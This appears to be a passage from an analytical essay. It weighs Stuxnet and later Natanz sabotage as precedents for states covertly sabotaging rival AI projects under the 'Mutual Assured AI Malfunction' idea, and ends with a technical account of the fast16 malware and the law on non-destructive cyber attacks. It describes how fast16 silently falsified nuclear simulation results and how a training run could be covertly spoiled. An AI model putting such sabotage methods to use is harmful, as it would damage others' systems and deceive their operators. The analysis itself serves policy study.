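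Iran spent little because it had hardly defended itself. Lindsay notes that it left default passwords in place and did not fix publicly known flaws. After Stuxnet was discovered, security companies around the world analysed it and released fixes for free.

The political scientist Brandon Valeriano doubts that this comparison shows much. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017), he called Stuxnet a likely outlier, an enormous operation against an isolated plant with rather cheap security. Slayton replied that it deserves study whether or not it was typical, because many states want to do the same thing. She is right, but one operation is weak evidence of what the next one will cost.

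The operation could have been worthwhile even if the attackers spent more than Iran did. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at about $10 billion a year, based partly on the revenue they were willing to lose over it. At that rate, a three-month delay would be worth $2.5 billion, several times what the attackers probably spent. The calculation is crude and leaves out what happened afterwards, but it helps to explain why two presidents paid for a method with such modest results.

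### Iran's suspected retaliation

Three later cyberattacks are usually counted among Stuxnet's harmful consequences. The first was Operation Ababil, which flooded American bank websites with traffic and for which US prosecutors charged seven Iranians. In August 2012 a program called Shamoon erased data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. In February 2014 hackers wiped computers at Las Vegas Sands, an American casino company.

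Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, describes scholarship arguing that Stuxnet prompted Iran's security services to prioritize cyber operations and began a kind of arms race. Slayton also thinks the worm probably spurred Iran to develop offensive and defensive capabilities and strengthened its resolve to enrich uranium. This is plausible, since Iran had just learned what such an attack could do and had less to fear from retaliating deniably than openly.

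Each attack also had a more immediate possible motive. Western governments were tightening sanctions on Iran's banks and oil exports in 2012. That April, a data-wiping program had struck Iran's own oil industry, and Shamoon resembles that attack much more closely than it resembles Stuxnet. Sheldon Adelson, who controlled Las Vegas Sands, had suggested a few months before the 2014 attack that the United States detonate a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. Iran might have carried out all three attacks without Stuxnet, though perhaps later or less competently, so it would be a mistake to attribute either all or none of the damage to Stuxnet. An article in War on the Rocks advises scepticism towards claims that an operation did or did not cause blowback, because the things researchers can count are often a poor measure of what governments fear.

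### The spread of the code

In The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, warns that the worm's discovery also allowed others, including Iran, to learn how to carry out similar attacks. He adds that the United States could hardly complain if its enemies then did so. In 2010, Albright and colleagues feared that a hostile state might modify the code and use it to shut down American power grids.

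Anyone could soon study the worm, because copies were on computers around the world and Symantec had published a detailed analysis within months. In September 2026 a reconstruction of its source code, the form of a program that people can read and edit, also became public. This makes the worm easier to study and adapt, but the effect is limited because Microsoft closed the Windows flaws long ago and the sabotage routines work only on equipment arranged like a cascade at Natanz. Anyone attacking a different plant would still need the kind of intelligence that made Stuxnet expensive.

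Slayton cites the blackouts that Russian hackers caused in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016 as examples of the sabotage other states now attempt. The hackers did not use Stuxnet's code, and they used a program written for power grids only in the 2016 attack. They might have attacked the grid without an American example, but Stuxnet had proved that computer code could break well-guarded machinery, and it made American objections to such attacks less persuasive.

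### Natanz in 2020 and 2021

Sabotage at Natanz continued after Stuxnet. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant there, according to Zetter in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Many officials and journalists attributed the sabotage to Israel. Unlike Stuxnet, it struck Iran's ability to replace centrifuges, which had saved the programme in 2010. Two months later Iran announced that it was building a new assembly hall inside the mountains near Natanz, where it would be harder to bomb or sabotage.

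On 11 April 2021 another explosion cut off the main and backup power to the centrifuge halls. Early reports blamed a cyberattack, but Iran later said that somebody had hidden explosives in equipment returning from repair abroad. David Albright told Zetter (The Intercept, 2021) that the aim was probably to destroy centrifuges, because a plant can restore its electricity quickly but a sudden loss of power can shake the rotors apart as they slow. A senior Iranian parliamentary official suggested that the blackout had damaged several thousand machines. If so, the bomb did several times the damage usually attributed to Stuxnet and did not require years of programming.

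The sabotage destroyed a large part of the plant's capacity for half a year, but it still delayed Iran by only a few months. The plant had almost fully recovered within seven months. In mid-November the IAEA found Iran feeding gas into 28 of its 31 installed cascades of IR-1s and all six of its cascades of the more advanced IR-2m. Iran had meanwhile restricted inspectors' access to Natanz. It also responded to the explosion within days by starting to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, up from 20. By the formula used above, reaching 60 per cent takes more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, at 90 per cent.

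Iran may have wanted a reason to enrich uranium to 60 per cent anyway. The United States had abandoned the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran had gone to 20 per cent under a law that its parliament passed after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020. President Hassan Rouhani nevertheless presented the move as a response to the sabotage, which gave him an easy justification.

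These later attacks also cast doubt on Barzashka's claim that Stuxnet may have been "of net benefit to Iran". She argued partly that the worm had made Iran more careful about protecting its nuclear sites. That care may have made another cyberattack harder, but it did not keep explosives out of Natanz. Her other reason, that the world relaxed because it wrongly believed the programme was crippled, has held up better, although it is hard to test.

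Iran probably lost between a few weeks and ten months of enrichment to Stuxnet, and it lost about seven months of full operation to the much more destructive blackout of 2021. The effects wore off because Iran still had its engineers, designs and workshops, and its reasons for wanting the programme. A state that relies on sabotage to hold back such a rival has to keep repeating it, and the rival learns from each attempt what to protect next. Israel and the United States moved on to air strikes in June 2025.

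## Whether Stuxnet is a precedent for sabotaging a rival's AI project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They predicted that states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use it to dominate them. The possible measures they listed ranged from hidden interference to missile strikes on data centres. The mildest was to quietly spoil a training run, the long computation on many thousands of chips that produces an AI model, and they likened this to Stuxnet.

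They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. They fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole control of such AI could invent new weapons fast enough to overwhelm everyone else. They write that American promises to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia. They think the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help.

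Stuxnet is a useful precedent for all this only if five things are true:

1. States can sabotage a rival's strategic programme without starting a war.
2. AI projects are at least as vulnerable as Natanz was.
3. Sabotage would delay an AI project long enough to matter.
4. The saboteur would know when to act.
5. The target's response would be tolerable.

### Sabotage without war

Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, the 2020 fire or the 2021 blackout. This is good evidence that a state can sabotage a rival's strategic programme without provoking a war, at least for a while.

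Stuxnet is weaker evidence that a standoff would last. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". When they wrote that in September 2025, American aircraft had already bombed Natanz, and a larger war began five months later. (Preemption is the wrong word for Stuxnet, which was preventive.) The sabotage did not cause those wars, since Iran's enrichment was the main grievance throughout. But anyone who takes Iran as the model should expect the covert phase to end, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

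*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists Nazi Germany and North Korea alongside Iran as targets of such sabotage. Barnett and Scher add that states have mostly done this in wartime, and ask whether any state has sabotaged private companies, which matters because companies build most advanced AI. Iran probably did when it struck American banks and the casino company Las Vegas Sands, but those attacks look like retaliation or harassment, and were not meant to stop a company from building something.

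### How exposed AI projects are

Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons to think AI projects are vulnerable. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI developers is "remarkably lax". Powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

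Events in 2026 support what they say about open attack. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon had by then given up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. According to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said in July that they had hit Amazon's central hub in Bahrain again, with cruise missiles, and claimed to have destroyed it.

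Russia and Ukraine have also attacked each other's data centres. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. One of the three was in Vladimir, east of Moscow, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*. Ukraine also hit data centres of the bank Sber. Both companies develop AI models, so these strikes are the closest thing yet to a state attack on AI developers. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) says they further hurt an industry that was already short of chips and electricity.

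Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, treats the attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. The attacks show that drones can disable a data centre for a long time. They are much less informative about covert sabotage, because the attackers were already at war and did not try to disguise the damage as a fault. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a state secretly spoiling another's training run, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a successful attempt might look like an engineering failure.

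Secretly sabotaging an AI project would in one respect be harder than sabotaging Natanz. The centrifuges at Natanz were nearly all alike, and the attackers had others of the same design to practise on. AI developers use different kinds of hardware, run by different companies in different places. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that defenders would therefore notice an attack and stop it before it reached most of the machines, by turning off the power if necessary. It adds that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have, which matches the usual estimate of a thousand broken machines out of roughly 8,700 installed.

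AI developers could also become better protected. In *Against racing to AGI*, a philosophical paper on whether states should race to build human-level AI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect large state-backed projects to be much more secure than today's companies, and perhaps to use AI systems to find and fix their own flaws. They add that states with strong cyber forces have carried out few cyberattacks with severe effects, even in wartime.

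Data centres may not stay above ground either. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground ones. This would be expensive, but Iran made a similar choice after the 2020 explosion at Natanz. For now, Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that determined states could get into most AI companies. But as at Natanz, sabotage would take much more work after that.

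### How long the delay would last

Unlike a centrifuge, an AI model can be backed up. Developers save copies throughout its training, so they can go back to the last good one after a fault.

The harm from sabotaging a training run depends almost entirely on how long the sabotage stays hidden. Suppose a run takes 100 days, the developer saves a copy of the model every day, and sabotage begins on day 60. If the engineers notice on day 65, they return to the copy from day 60 and lose about five days. If they notice only when the finished model performs poorly, they lose 40 days, plus the time it takes to work out which copy was the last good one. MIRI doubts that sabotage would stay hidden for long, because developers track a model's performance meticulously during training. Sabotage was easier to hide at Natanz, where breakdowns were routine.

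A saboteur might do more harm by making a rival distrust its own AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that China might tamper with an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to use it for military work. Stuxnet similarly made Iran distrust its instruments, but the effect didn't last, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

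A destroyed data centre takes longer to repair than a spoiled training run. The damaged Amazon sites were out of action for about as long as Natanz took to recover from the 2021 blackout. Yet Amazon told its customers to move to other regions and, according to Haranas, had committed $220 billion to new infrastructure in 2026. A rival that wanted to stop American AI would have to hit many sites belonging to several such companies. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

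Ideas are even harder to destroy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that much progress in AI comes from better algorithms and chips, neither of which depends on a big data centre in a particular place. They conclude that sabotage might slow AI development but could not halt it permanently, and that developers will eventually need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Similarly, Iran recovered because it still had its engineers and designs. AI developers have a further advantage because they can copy a finished model to another site, which Iran could not do with its enriched uranium.

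Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage need not stop superintelligence to be useful. That is fair, and a short delay could matter more in AI than it did at Natanz, where a few months changed little because nobody was racing Iran to build a first bomb. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. On that estimate, a six-month delay to American developers would have erased their lead. But most credible estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused are shorter than that, and the attacker would catch up only if its own project kept advancing.

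Keeping a rival's AI project shut down would require repeated attacks. Barnett and Scher wonder whether each side would eventually run out of methods as the other strengthened its defences. MIRI's essay mentions exercises in which people played the US and Chinese governments, and both sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The projects slowed but continued, much as Natanz did after 2010. In what the essay calls a limited sample, no espionage, cyberattack or even missile strike had yet stopped AI development.

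### Knowing when to act

At Natanz the attackers could watch the danger grow through the inspectors' reports, though these could not reveal whether Iran wanted a bomb.

No inspectors visit AI developers on a foreign government's behalf. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a state watching a rival's AI projects could easily make either of two mistakes. It might attack needlessly after seeing the rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a new algorithm and fail to act in time. Counting chips and data centres would not have warned anyone about DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because its makers had spent so little on it. A government would also have to watch a dozen or more companies, each with its own sites and methods, and its spying might look like an attempt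 to steal the technology, which would raise tensions.

Critics also object that AI development has no event as clear as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because a state can approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a usable line is the point where a huge fleet of AI systems is "fully autonomously engineering the next generation of AI". They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. MIRI's essay argues that this line is too late, because AI takes over the research gradually and a state that waits until AI does all of it has almost no room for error.

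Their other answer is that a threat can work without a precise line. They cite the American power grid, which no rival has taken down even though Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. The example is not very strong, because rivals might have left the grid alone for other reasons. The answer also addresses only half of the objection. A vague threat may frighten the state building the AI, but the state planning the sabotage still has to decide when to begin, and a vague line doesn't help it decide.

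Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspections and other forms of verification, which would help, but states need a way to get them. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to make the threat.

The critics pay little attention to a second timing problem, which comes from the Natanz record. The attackers set up Stuxnet's control servers four years before the clearest losses, and they could wait that long because the IR-1 hardly changed in the meantime. Developers replace AI models, and the chips and software they train them on, much faster. A government that began to prepare only when it saw an alarming project would probably finish too late, and one that began years ahead would be preparing against a system that did not exist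 yet. Hendrycks and Khoja say that cyber commands already have every reason to prepare attacks on rival data centres in peacetime. That is surely true, but Stuxnet relied on detailed knowledge of one plant, which is more than general access to a data centre provides.

### How the target would respond

Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not be sure who was behind Stuxnet, whereas China and the United States are both nuclear powers and each would know whom to suspect of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

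Iran was also defying the UN Security Council at the time of Stuxnet, which made other governments slow to object. Nobody has ordered any AI developer to stop. Wildeford and Delaney note that states regard training AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change. They argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor, so sabotaging its project is a form of self-defence, and that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes may well shift, but until they do, the first state to act on this view will be attacking a country whose government and public think they have done nothing wrong.

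Civilian users raise the risk further. Stuxnet's sabotage code did almost nothing outside one kind of plant, but an attack on a data centre could disrupt hospitals and banks that share it with AI researchers. The strikes on Yandex mattered to ordinary Russians because many services run on its computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building AI data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney also recommends separating them from critical infrastructure, because an attack on AI could otherwise look like an attack on the economy or the armed forces. Few companies currently have a commercial reason to separate them.

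Delaney has tried to quantify the whole argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. The inputs are one researcher's guesses, but the calculation shows how three fairly likely steps can be unlikely to all happen. His estimate also covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, so the chance that covert sabotage alone would be enough must be lower.

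In an earlier RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were more worried about the standoff itself. They expected each side to study the other's projects "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and thought the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that frightened states would be tempted to attack even if the theory called MAIM did not exist. They think Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

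They are right that critics sometimes blame MAIM for risks that exist anyway. But they also recommend that states keep their AI projects open to sabotage, and that vulnerability would be a choice. Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to disperse and protect it so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND study, likewise seeks to prevent conflict by making AI development more resilient.

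Natanz supports the RAND paper's prediction of how targets will respond. Iran protected its plant after each attack and never agreed to leave it exposed. But the case does not settle which policy would be safer. A well-protected project is harder to sabotage quietly, so a frightened rival may skip sabotage and launch missiles, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn. They could not determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

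### Whether secret sabotage can deter

Deterrence works by changing what another state expects to happen, so sabotage that stays entirely secret can only be preventive. Stuxnet could not deter Iran while Iran still blamed its losses on bad engineering, because Iran did not know there was a threat.

Sabotage can deter a target that knows it is being sabotaged, even if it does not know who is responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise write that MAIM does not depend on attribution. A government may hesitate to spend billions on a project it expects to fail, whoever the saboteur is. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment, which threatens further harm in return.

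Denial is a weak deterrent when the prize is very large. Say that a project costs *c*, that success is worth *V*, and that sabotage stops the project with probability *p*. A government that cares only about the average result will go ahead as long as

(1 − *p*)·*V* > *c*

If a government values success at a hundred times the project's cost, sabotage has to work more than 99 per cent of the time to deter it. The government may value world domination, or protection from someone else's, even more highly. A cautious government might give up at a lower rate, as MIRI's essay allows. But Rehman and his colleagues also object that a state loses its project whether it obeys the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed.

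Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that carries on would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose safer ways of developing AI, and would reveal how determined it was. They add that its rivals could respond with increasingly harsh measures, each a warning of the next. The threat of serious harm beyond losing the project makes their case for deterrence much more plausible. But it also moves their argument from denial to punishment, which MIRI's essay describes as far more likely to escalate out of control. It also conflicts with their claim that attribution is unnecessary, because a state cannot heed a warning, or bargain for the attacks to stop, unless it has some idea who is behind them.

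If Austin Carson is right that rivals sometimes keep each other's secrets, a state could sabotage a rival's AI project as a private warning, without either government telling the public. But a target that understood the warning would look for the flaw that the attack used and fix it. Iran did so in 2010, and Stuxnet was soon useless against it. It is therefore hard for a state to reveal enough about its best method to make a threat believable while keeping that method secret and ready for use.

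After June 2010 Iran knew that foreign states could reach its centrifuges, and it still installed thousands more. Iran might have gone further or faster without the fear of more sabotage, but there is no sign that the worm deterred it from enriching uranium. As evidence about MAIM, Stuxnet supports the prediction that states will try to sabotage a programme they fear, but gives almost no support to the hope that the prospect of sabotage will persuade the other side to stop.

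### Norway, Natanz and North Korea

Two other operations are arguably as close a precedent as Stuxnet. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos, trained and sent by Britain, blew up the equipment that made heavy water at Vemork in occupied Norway. German physicists wanted heavy water for a nuclear reactor, and no other plant in Europe could supply it in quantity. The commandos killed nobody, and the plant was producing again within months. American bombers attacked it that November. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining stock home in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it and killed Norwegian civilians on board. Germany never came close to a bomb, but historians can't give the saboteurs much of the credit because Germany had given the project low priority before the raid.

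The other case is North Korea. In 2017 Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile programme. Many of its missiles then failed in tests, though bad manufacturing could also explain this. North Korea changed designs and successfully tested intercontinental-range missiles later in 2017. Reuters had reported in 2015 that the United States also tried a version of Stuxnet on North Korea's nuclear programme, at about the time of the attack on Iran, and failed because it could not reach the right computers.

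| | Norway, 1943–44 | Natanz, to 2010 | North Korea, from about 2014 | A rival's AI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open war at the time | Yes | No | No | No |
| Target had nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes | Yes, for the United States or China |
| What the saboteurs attacked | The only large source of a scarce material | Machines in one plant | Missiles, reportedly | Computations that developers can repeat elsewhere |
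| Disguised as an accident | No | Yes | Reportedly unadmitted | Yes, in the covert version |
| Effect | Output resumed within months | Weeks to ten months of enrichment lost | Unknown | Unknown |

Stuxnet is the closest of the three to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had in mind, because it was a covert cyberattack in peacetime on a programme that might one day have shifted the balance of power. Among known operations, perhaps only fast16, a program designed to falsify calculations without breaking anything, is closer in method.

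North Korea is a better guide to the risks than Iran because it already had nuclear weapons. The reported sabotage there did not lead to war, which gives MAIM some support if the reports are right. But North Korea had far less power to retaliate than China or the United States, and the failure of the Stuxnet-style attack there suggests that success at Natanz depended on unusually good access.

The raid on Vemork is the closest match for an attack on the supply of advanced chips, which, like heavy water in 1943, come from very few places. It has least in common with spoiling a training run. Destroying the chip supply would delay an AI project much longer than spoiling one run, but it would be impossible to pass off as a fault.

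## Sabotage without physical damage and the legal position of attacks on AI projects

Sabotaging an AI training run would probably cause no physical damage. The chips would keep working, but the developer would end up with a bad model. Stuxnet is a poor guide to the law on this kind of sabotage because the case for calling it a use of force rests mostly on the centrifuges it broke. The program fast16, which dates from 2005 and falsified the results of scientific software, is a closer match. Researchers first described it in April 2026, but lawyers had considered a milder version of the problem well before then.

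### Centrifuges that merely run badly

Foltz imagined a milder worm that only made the centrifuges run badly or not at all, and he was unsure whether states would consider it a use of force. A thousand IR-1 centrifuges did about 17 per cent of the enrichment at Natanz, so a worm that cut every machine's output by 17 per cent for a year would have prevented as much enrichment as the loss of a thousand machines for that year, without physically damaging any of them.

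Under the *Tallinn Manual*, breaking the thousand centrifuges is a use of force by itself. Slowing all of them without breaking any would have to be judged by the manual's looser factors, which give no firm answer. A power-grid example from CCDCOE suggests that it would not be a use of force. The analysis finds it doubtful that cutting off electricity to many homes for days is a use of force if nobody is hurt and no equipment is damaged. If that is doubtful, it must be even more doubtful that making a plant produce less enriched uranium than its engineers expected is a use of force.

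Article 2(4) is partly meant to protect the security of states, so the best argument on the other side is that a disruption serious enough to affect a state's security should count as force, whatever the means. On this view, the meaning of a general word in a treaty of unlimited duration can also change over time. CCDCOE replies that economic and political pressure can affect a state's security too, yet the Charter's drafters left it out. That shows only that harm to security is not enough on its own. A worm that slows a centrifuge also interferes with a machine on foreign soil, which an embargo does not. CCDCOE's other reply, that as of 2021 it found little state practice to suggest that the meaning of "force" had changed, is harder to answer.

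Foltz grouped two cases that probably deserve different answers. A centrifuge that runs at 83 per cent is still useful to its owner, but one that will not run is as useless as a broken one until it restarts.

### How fast16 chose its programs

Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade published the first analysis, SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026). Fast16 is the name of a driver, a component that runs at the deepest level of Windows. Its makers compiled the driver in July 2005 and the program that carried it in August. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, somebody uploaded a copy to a public virus-scanning service in October 2017. Guerrero-Saade found it there in 2019, but he and Kamluk worked out its purpose only years later, with the help of AI.

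The driver sat between the computer's disk and its memory, so it could alter a program while Windows was loading it and leave the stored file untouched. It altered only programs built with an Intel compiler, a tool that turns the code people write into instructions a machine can run. It searched those programs for 101 short patterns of instructions and rewrote the code where it found them. SentinelOne ran the patterns against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more. The strongest candidates for its intended targets were LS-DYNA, an American program for simulating crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese engineering package; and MOHID, which models water.

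In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and identified a similar program, AUTODYN, as another. A third set of instructions may be for a program that nobody has identified. Symantec also sorted the patterns into nine or ten groups, each written for a different version of the software. One group for an older version seems to have been written after a group for a newer one. Perhaps the users went back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and the attackers followed them. That would mean the attackers had a continuing source of information on what the users were running. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal, and it depends on the groups appearing in the order they were written.

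### Wrong answers that agreed

An implosion bomb uses high explosives to squeeze a uranium core until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. Designers simulate the squeeze on a computer because real tests are expensive and hard to hide. The LS-DYNA attack first checked that the user had chosen one of three mathematical models for high explosives. Before interfering, it then waited until one quantity in the simulation had reached five times its starting value and the density had reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre, so it would not have affected the results of a car-crash simulation.

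The density was the clue to the target. Reversemode's independent analysis *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* had found the reference value 19.0 in the code in April and published it, unidentified, in case a reader recognised it. David Albright, whose institute had earlier matched Stuxnet's frequencies to the IR-1 centrifuge, recognised it as the density of solid uranium, which is about 19 g/cm³. Symantec concluded that uranium can reach 30 g/cm³ only under the shock of an implosion.

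Above that density, fast16 lowered the stresses that LS-DYNA calculated inside the metal, which at such densities are in effect its pressure. The share of the true value that remained fell in a straight line, from all of it at a density of 30 to one per cent at 60. For a density *ρ* between those limits, the share was

*k* = 1 − 0.99 × (*ρ* − 30) / 30

At a density of 31 the pressure was about 3 per cent too low, and at 33 about 10 per cent. Albright thinks Iranian simulations of the time were probably reaching densities of about 31 to 33. Some of the AUTODYN versions lowered the pressure more. One cut it to a tenth of its true value by a density of 40, so at 33 it was already 27 per cent too low. Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found errors of 1 to 5 per cent unusual. By that standard much of the tampering was large enough to notice, which fits Symantec's suspicion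 that the users sometimes saw that something was wrong.

Analysts disagree about what the users would have concluded. In Zero Day's account, the false figures made successful simulations look like failures, and the engineers wasted time correcting sound designs. But such a simulation calculates each instant from the one before, so if the pressure is too low, the metal resists less at the next step and the explosives compress it further. Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?* (2026) therefore argues that the core became "unphysically soft" and compressed too much. Symantec's test supports this, since the tampered run also compressed the metal too much. A bad design might then have looked like a good one. Symantec leaves open whether the users saw false successes, false failures or plain anomalies, but thinks any of these would have slowed the work.

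An engineer who distrusts a result will usually run it again on another computer, so the makers designed the program to copy itself to other Windows machines on the same local network, where it would produce the same wrong answer. Guerrero-Saade told NPR's Fountain (2026) that "the idea was to drive these people nuts". The program stayed off any machine where it detected one of 18 security products, and it did not try to spread beyond the network.

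### The suspected target and the suspected maker

Albright says the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed all point to Iran, although he cannot exclude North Korea or Syria. According to Zero Day, academic papers show that people in Iran were using both programs at the time. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) notes that the 2015 nuclear deal barred Iran from using "computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". But the deal came ten years after fast16, so it is weak evidence of what Iranian engineers were doing in 2005.

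If the American estimate of 2007 was right, Iran had stopped its weapons work nearly two years before somebody compiled fast16. Israeli and German agencies believed that Iran had resumed it in 2005. Albright thinks the work continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations instead of physical tests. The makers may also have been targeting a programme they wrongly believed to be active. That is harder to reconcile with the versions tailored to successive releases of the software, which suggest that the makers were following real users.

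Reversemode also compares fast16's settings with a video of an implosion simulation that Israel's prime minister showed in 2018, which he said came from Iran's secret nuclear archive. Judging by how far the core shrinks on screen, Reversemode estimates that its density reaches about 47, which is far beyond what Iran could have expected and equal to one of the values in fast16's settings. Two problems weaken this match. Density depends on the cube of the radius, so a 3 per cent error in measuring the radius changes the result by about 9 per cent. The value of 47 also sets only how steeply the tampering increases, and a sabotaged simulation need not stop at that density. The analyst says that he is not qualified to settle the matter.

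The main evidence of an American role is an NSA file that the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. It lists drivers that the agency's hackers might find on a computer they had broken into, so that they could avoid disrupting somebody else's operation. The entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA evidently knew of the program long before the security industry did, and did not regard it as hostile. But the list also covered other countries' tools, so the entry does not prove that the agency made fast16. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the program "probably US in origin", while Zero Day names the United States, Israel or another ally. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment to Fountain, and the Israeli military did not reply. American authorship is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than for Stuxnet, where officials described the operation to reporters.

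Zero Day rightly treats fast16 and Stuxnet as contemporaries, because Stuxnet's makers registered its control servers in November 2005, about two months after the fast16 files were ready. SentinelOne presents fast16 as at least five years older, which is true only if one counts from Stuxnet's discovery.

### Loss of functionality

Foltz's stopped centrifuges are an example of what lawyers call loss of functionality, in which a system stops working, or stops working properly, without physical damage. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) discusses the issue under several rules but does not fully settle it.

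They agreed that a state sometimes violates another country's sovereignty by remotely causing a loss of functionality there, but they disagreed on how serious the loss must be. They reached no agreement on lesser interference, such as making a program operate differently, which is what fast16 did. CCDCOE notes in its analysis of the blackout that some of them thought an operation with severe but non-destructive effects on critical infrastructure would be an armed attack, which would allow the target state to act in self-defence.

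They went into most detail on the law governing the conduct of war, where they had to decide which cyber operations count as "attacks" and so come under the rules that protect civilians. Most counted an operation as an attack if the victim had to replace physical components to restore the system. Some would also count one that forced the victim to reinstall the operating system, and a few would count any loss of function, however it was caused.

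The replacement test would also be easy to apply to Article 2(4), and it stays close to physical damage, but it draws a rather arbitrary line. Foltz's worm would be force if Iran had to buy new controllers, but not if it could reload the old ones. A fault that destroys one cheap circuit board would be nearer to force than one that keeps a plant idle for a year while programmers look for the cause. How long the system is out of use and how much depends on it seem better measures of harm than whether a part needs replacing.

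Fast16 is a harder case than Foltz's on any of these tests. The computers kept working and carried out their altered instructions correctly, but the users lost accurate information about a bomb. If a false result had foreseeably led someone to build a device that exploded in the wrong way, the damage would count. Albright doubts that this would have happened.

### What governments have said

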